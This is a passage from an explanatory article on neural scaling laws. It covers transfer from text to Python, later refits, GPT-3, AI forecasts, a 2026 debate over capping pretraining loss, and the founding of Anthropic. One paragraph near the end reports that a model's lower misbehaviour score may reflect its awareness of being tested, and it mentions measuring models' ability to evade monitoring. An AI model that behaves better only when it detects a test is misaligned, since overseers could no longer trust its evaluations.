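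They chose Python code as the target, with 22 billion characters from public GitHub repositories, and trained models of many sizes in three ways:

- on Python alone, from scratch;
- on ordinary English text, then on Python;
- on an equal mixture of text and code in other programming languages, then on Python.

They varied the amount of Python over about four orders of magnitude and stopped each run when the loss on unseen Python stopped improving.

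The effective data transferred, D_T, is the extra Python a model trained from scratch would need to match the loss of a pre-trained model of the same size fine-tuned on D_F characters of Python. To find it, the researchers plotted the loss of the from-scratch models against dataset size, found the dataset size at which the curve reached the fine-tuned model's loss, and subtracted D_F. For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, D_T was about 1,000 times D_F.

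When Python was scarce, the results followed a simple law:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

| Pre-training data | k | α | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 1.9 × 10^4 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 2.1 × 10^5 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

The exponent for model size, β, is the same in both rows. Hernandez and colleagues guessed that β depends on the network design and the target data, and that α measures how close the two datasets are, with a smaller α meaning closer. Since β is about twice α for text, making the model ten times larger increases transfer about as much as using a hundred times more fine-tuning data. The law also implies that pre-training has the same effect as multiplying the size of a small fine-tuning dataset, by a factor that shrinks as the dataset grows. With text pre-training, using ten times more Python data makes this factor 6.6 times smaller.

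"Scaling Laws for Transfer" applies the law to a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. The formula gives zero transfer at zero data, which is plainly wrong, so the paper uses one character of Python to stand for none. Then D_F^α is 1, N^β is about 18,700, and multiplying by k gives roughly 3.7 × 10^8 characters. Pre-training on English text would be worth that much Python, or nearly 2% of the study's whole Python dataset. Showing the model 300 characters of examples multiplies the figure by 300^0.18, or 2.8, which brings it to about a billion characters. For a model pre-trained on the mixture of text and code, the starting value is 4.1 × 10^9 characters, and the examples multiply it by 1.7.

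Hernandez and colleagues meant this estimate to suggest why very large models can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt. They called it speculative, with good reason. It extrapolates to models two orders of magnitude larger than their largest and datasets five orders of magnitude smaller than their smallest. It also relies on treating examples in a prompt as training data, although learning from a prompt is a different process from training.

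Web text already contains some Python, which could explain the apparent transfer from text to Python. The larger text-only models did about as well on Python as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of their text. To test this explanation, the researchers added that much Python to the text. If stray Python had produced the earlier performance, the effective data should have doubled. It increased by a factor of 4.5, so most of the original effect was probably real transfer.

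### Ossification and other limits

The law covers only cases where the fine-tuning data is less than a tenth of what a model of that size can use. With plentiful data, pre-training could hurt performance. Once they had more than 100 million characters of Python, models with about a million parameters did better when trained from scratch than when pre-trained. The pre-trained models did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much data as they should have needed.

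Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification. They suggested that pre-training leaves the weights in a poor starting position from which the network cannot fully recover. They used settings tuned for training on English from scratch and did not test whether better settings would eliminate the problem. They also warned that large models might behave differently.

The transfer law was tested with Python as the only target dataset, so it was unknown whether other pairs of datasets would follow a power law. Models trained from scratch on Python also did not fit the joint law for model size and data that had worked for English. Without such a fit, the transfer law can be used to estimate how much data pre-training saves, but not to predict the loss. The group thought more careful tuning would probably have fixed the poor fit.

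### Later tests of transfer

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, looked at two things that the OpenAI experiments had left out: several targets, and the length of pre-training. He took 15 snapshots of one Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on small samples of five datasets, in 750 runs. The law he fitted was

L = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E

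where p is the number of pre-training steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is the irreducible loss. G is the "transfer gap", the part that more pre-training cannot remove and only fine-tuning data can reduce.

The gap was 0.17 for new mathematics papers, 0.60 for company emails, 1.31 for a statistics textbook and 2.57 for an invented encyclopedia. It was only 0.55 for the genome of a house cat, although DNA is nothing like English. Barnett attributes this to the genome's high irreducible loss, which means that it contains little the model could learn and so little to transfer. This explanation is plausible, but it means that G doesn't measure only the distance between datasets. Because he used one model size and at most 1,100 tokens of fine-tuning data, his results cannot confirm or refute OpenAI's exponent of 0.38.

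The most direct refit of the 2021 equation produced results that conflict with the original ones. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (Li, Bonassi and colleagues, 2026) applied the equation to Transformers that diagnose heart conditions from electrical recordings. Across six tasks, the data exponent ranged from 0.42 to 2.59. It was largest for the tasks closest to the pre-training, where Hernandez and colleagues had expected it to be smallest. The exponent for model size was negative on all six tasks, so smaller models saved relatively more data. These models learned to assign diagnoses rather than predict the next token, and the exponents are rough because Li and colleagues estimated them from points picked at random on smoothed curves. Even so, noise would not easily explain a change of sign on all six tasks. The exponents in the 2021 table are probably specific to text, Python and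 that training set-up.

Results from other studies differ on which resource matters most. In *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025), performance on image tasks depended most on the amount of pre-training data, then on model size, and least on fine-tuning data. The OpenAI law has no term for the amount of pre-training data, because OpenAI did not vary it.

Later work has given more support to the idea that transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other. Hernandez and colleagues had described α as measuring transfer in one direction, so text could help with Python more than Python helps with text. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) estimated transfer among 38 human languages and found almost no correlation between how much one language helps another and how much the second helps the first, although closely related languages with the same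 script tended to help each other equally. They also included effective data in their formula for the loss, counting each token of a helpful language as a fraction of a token in the target language. On mixtures of languages left out of the fit, their formula explained 82% of the variation in loss, compared with 61% for the Chinchilla formula.

Transfer between programming languages is also asymmetric. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, compared training on one language twice over with training on it once alongside a second language. For six of the seven languages, adding any of the others helped. For Python, only Java helped, and the other five raised the loss by 1% to 3%. This fits a remark in the 2021 paper that Python data is worth much more than other code to a model meant for Python. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) used a fitted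 law that accounts for such asymmetry to divide a training budget among six types of scan. One type that gained little from the other five received 56% of the budget, and the loss fell on all six.

Researchers have also seen something like ossification in much larger models. Longpre and colleagues compared 2-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on one language with models fine-tuned from a multilingual one. The fine-tuned models did better at first, but the models trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers offer no explanation for this. The compute needed to overtake grew as N^1.65, where N is the number of parameters, so the number of tokens needed grew as about N^0.65. The benefit of pre-training therefore lasts for more tokens in larger models.

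Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that too much pre-training can make a model worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned snapshots of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The snapshot from 3 trillion tokens of pre-training scored up to 3% worse afterwards than the one from 2.3 trillion, although it had been the better model before fine-tuning. In smaller controlled experiments, they added random noise to the weights and found that the same amount of noise did more damage after longer pre-training. Weights that are too easily disturbed are nearly the opposite of the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI proposed, in which the weights are too rigid. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, and it is unclear whether it would with more.

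## GPT-3, AI forecasting and the founding of Anthropic

Four months after the paper on language, OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger than any in the earlier paper's experiments. GPT-3 was the first big test of the scaling laws outside the range of those experiments. Forecasters soon began using the same laws to estimate when much more capable AI might arrive.

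### GPT-3's design and its loss

Several of GPT-3's design choices came from the scaling work. Brown and colleagues trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. Their model with roughly 3 billion parameters took about as much compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model with 355 million. Because a network's shape barely affects its loss, they chose each model's width and depth to suit the layout of their processors. They also used larger batches for larger models, from 0.5 million to 3.2 million tokens, guided by measurements of how noisy the training updates were.

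The project's main hypothesis also drew on the scaling laws. Loss fell smoothly with scale and correlated with performance on many tasks, so the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt might improve just as strongly. To test this, the researchers trained eight models on 300 billion tokens each, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

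Loss fell with compute as the scaling laws had predicted. Brown and colleagues added six tiny models to the plot, the smallest with 100,000 parameters, and found that the trend continued for another two orders of magnitude with little or no departure from a power law. Their fitted line, 2.57 × C^−0.048 with C in petaflop-days, gives a loss of 1.73 nats for GPT-3's compute budget, compared with 1.76 from the January law.

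Task scores were less regular. The average over 42 benchmarks and the score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, both rose steadily with model size. But on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, presenting the task as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with several solved examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10. Every model did worse with one example than with none. GPT-3 also scored 49.4% on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, which is no better than guessing.

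Many researchers were more struck by how regularly capabilities grew. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a workshop on GPT-3, quotes a participant who said this growth "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics".

### Three forecasts built on the laws

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take, with 2020 methods, to train an AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when someone would be able to afford that much compute. Kaplan, Henighan and their co-authors thank Cotra and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in the first two scaling papers.

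Cotra gave about two thirds of the forecast's weight to a comparison with the human brain. She assumed that the model would need roughly as much computation per second as a brain, and derived a parameter count from that. Because a brain's size does not show how much training the model needs, she drew partly on the scaling laws from Kaplan and colleagues and assumed that the number of training examples grows as the parameter count to the power 0.8. The amount of training also depends on the "horizon", the length of experience the model needs before it can tell whether it did well, which could be a second for predicting a word or years for running a company.

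The choice of scaling law has little effect on Cotra's forecast. For a model 1,000 times larger, Cotra's exponent requires about 250 times as much data, the overfitting rule of January 2020 about 170 times as much, and the later Chinchilla rule 1,000 times as much. The choice therefore changes the required compute by at most a factor of about six, while Cotra's horizons span nine orders of magnitude. The forecast's median date was around 2050, and Cotra moved it to 2040 two years later.

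Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, relied on the laws more directly in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. A model first lowers its loss by learning easy regularities, such as spelling and grammar. After that, Branwen argued, it can only keep improving by learning facts, keeping track of who knows what, and eventually reasoning. The essay extends GPT-3's loss trend to 1,000 times the compute and gets a loss of 1.24 nats.

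That extension goes far past the point where the 2020 laws start to contradict each other. The essay also says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second in nats. In nats, the loss fell by about a quarter, from 2.3 to 1.73. The mistake doesn't damage the main argument and arguably helps it, since the same new abilities came with a smaller drop in loss. The argument is weakest in its step from loss to reasoning, because the laws predict the loss but not which skills a model needs to reach it.

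In a December 2020 post, *Extrapolating GPT-N Performance*, Lukas Finnveden plotted the benchmark scores of the eight GPT-3 models against their loss, fitted curves, and used the scaling laws to convert loss into compute. GPT-3 scored about as well as the trend in the smaller models predicted. Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, which would cost about $1 billion in 2020 prices, or perhaps a tenth of that with better software. The method relies on the relationships between compute and loss and between loss and scores continuing to hold, but only the first had been tested over many orders of magnitude.

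### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

The second regularity often fails for individual tasks. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic examined this in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Their clearest example is GPT-3's accuracy at adding three-digit numbers. Every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Nobody could have predicted from the smooth loss curve how large a model had to be to do this arithmetic. Ganguli and colleagues argued that such models are hard to govern because predictable loss encourages companies to invest in bigger ones, even though nobody can list their specific skills and harms in advance.

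The scoring explanation that Schaeffer and colleagues gave in 2023 fits this case, since a sum with one wrong digit counts as entirely wrong. Forecasters can also choose a measure that changes more predictably with scale. OpenAI said in its GPT-4 technical report (2023) that it had predicted the model's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its success rate on a set of programming problems from runs with at most a thousandth. But the same report describes a task on which larger models had performed worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

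Another reply is to forecast through an intermediate measure of general ability. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods. Some predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, while others first predict a general measure, such as the ratings models earn in head-to-head comparisons, and then convert it into a score. The paper forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a fairly close 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. This approach works for existing benchmarks on which models already score above zero, but not for abilities that nobody has thought to test.

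The philosopher Toby Ord made a different objection in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He argues that people associate "scaling laws" with good returns, when the laws describe terrible ones. He finds the regularity impressive, but notes that halving the loss takes a million times as much compute.

Ord's arithmetic is right, but total loss may be the wrong thing to halve, because part of it is irreducible. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, halving only the reducible loss takes about 50 times as much compute. That is still expensive, and each further halving multiplies the compute by about 50 again. A more basic reply is that users pay for what a model can do, not for its loss. GPT-3's loss was a quarter lower than GPT-2's, and that reduction came with a jump in arithmetic and many other abilities, so small reductions can be worth a lot. Ord's objection is strongest when applied to budgets,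 because steady progress requires exponentially growing spending if the methods stay fixed.

### The 2026 argument over loss as a speed limit

These questions became practical in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor their models better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on held-out data from the company's own code. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, before the company trains it to be an assistant.

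In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki, who proposed the limit, accepted the point that Ganguli and colleagues had made about GPT-3. He expected "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but did not know what they would be. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

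Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the January 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which calls loss "an excellent research tool" and includes Anthropic's own curve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, lists the values. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and was still 0.279 in February 2025. By April 2026 it was 0.250. The latest public model, Fable 5.2, reached 0.237, and an unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.225. Each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, and neither set of numbers can be compared with the 2020 losses.

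Kaplan's main complaint is that pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of later training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. This can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. The table shows Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

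| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss sets a lower bound on its capabilities but no upper bound. Kaplan and colleagues had found in 2020 that, for models with no further training, loss predicted performance on other text. The new figures don't contradict that finding, but they show how much of a modern model's ability it leaves out.

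Kaplan also argues that companies could easily make their loss look worse than it is by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training. This would cost them almost nothing, since customers don't pay for low loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still have infinite loss. They think auditors would catch such an obvious change but might struggle to catch subtler ones.

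The remaining worry is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. The evidence for this is thin. 机器之心 reports that in Anthropic's automated tests, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may explain its lower score. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Larsen and colleagues share many of Kaplan's doubts about a limit on loss but would still welcome one as a start.

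Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, less than about 320 times GPT-3's compute. Finnveden had thought that mastering a set of much easier benchmarks with 2020 methods would take 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. In his post, Kaplan attributes the models' relatively low training compute to algorithmic progress, which has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, though companies still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

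The 2020 laws describe what happens when a developer scales up one fixed recipe. A better recipe moves the whole curve down, but the laws don't predict how often recipes will improve or by how much. "Algorithmic" progress also includes better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for model improvements. Their largest runs used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, so the proportions could be quite different at the frontier.

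### The authors who went to Anthropic

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. At least nine of the 23 people who wrote the three scaling papers worked at Anthropic at some point.

| Author | Scaling papers | Role at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jared Kaplan | All three | Co-founder |
| Sam McCandlish | All three | Co-founder |
| Dario Amodei | Language; other domains | Co-founder |
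| Tom Brown | Language; other domains | Co-founder |
| Benjamin Mann | Other domains | Co-founder |
| Tom Henighan | All three | Researcher |
| Danny Hernandez | Transfer | Researcher |
| Daniel Ziegler | Other domains | Researcher |
| John Schulman | Other domains | Researcher, August 2024 to February 2025 |

All four people who wrote the transfer paper are on the list of founders. Other founders, including Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark and Chris Olah, did not write any of the three scaling laws papers.

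Amodei's belief in scale predated the papers. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he traced it to his work on speech recognition at Baidu, which began in 2014. He was new to the field and tried making the networks bigger, training them for longer and giving them more data, and they kept getting better. After he left, Hestness and colleagues measured the same pattern at Baidu.

While at OpenAI, Dario Amodei wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he described to Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Dario Amodei*. The hypothesis was that clever techniques matter much less than a short list of ingredients: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or earning rewards. Two further ingredients concerned numerical stability, so that a very large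 network trains without breaking down. Amodei dates the document to 2017 but also says that GPT-1 had just come out, and GPT-1 was released in June 2018. He regards the scaling laws for pretraining as one example of the hypothesis, but recalls being only about 50% confident when he first saw the scaling of language models in 2019.

The reasons for the departure are disputed. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the group shared two beliefs: that models would keep improving with more compute, and that scale was not enough without work on safety. In the interview with Fridman, he denied that they had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and said it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. He spoke more bluntly in Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* about the need for a company's leaders to be trustworthy and sincere. In its December 2020 announcement, OpenAI mentioned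 no quarrel. It said that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research, and that it supported the move.

Neither account mentions a disagreement about the scaling laws, and OpenAI and Anthropic both went on building larger models. Alec Radford and Mark Chen, who also worked on the papers, stayed at OpenAI for years, and Chen later became its chief research officer.
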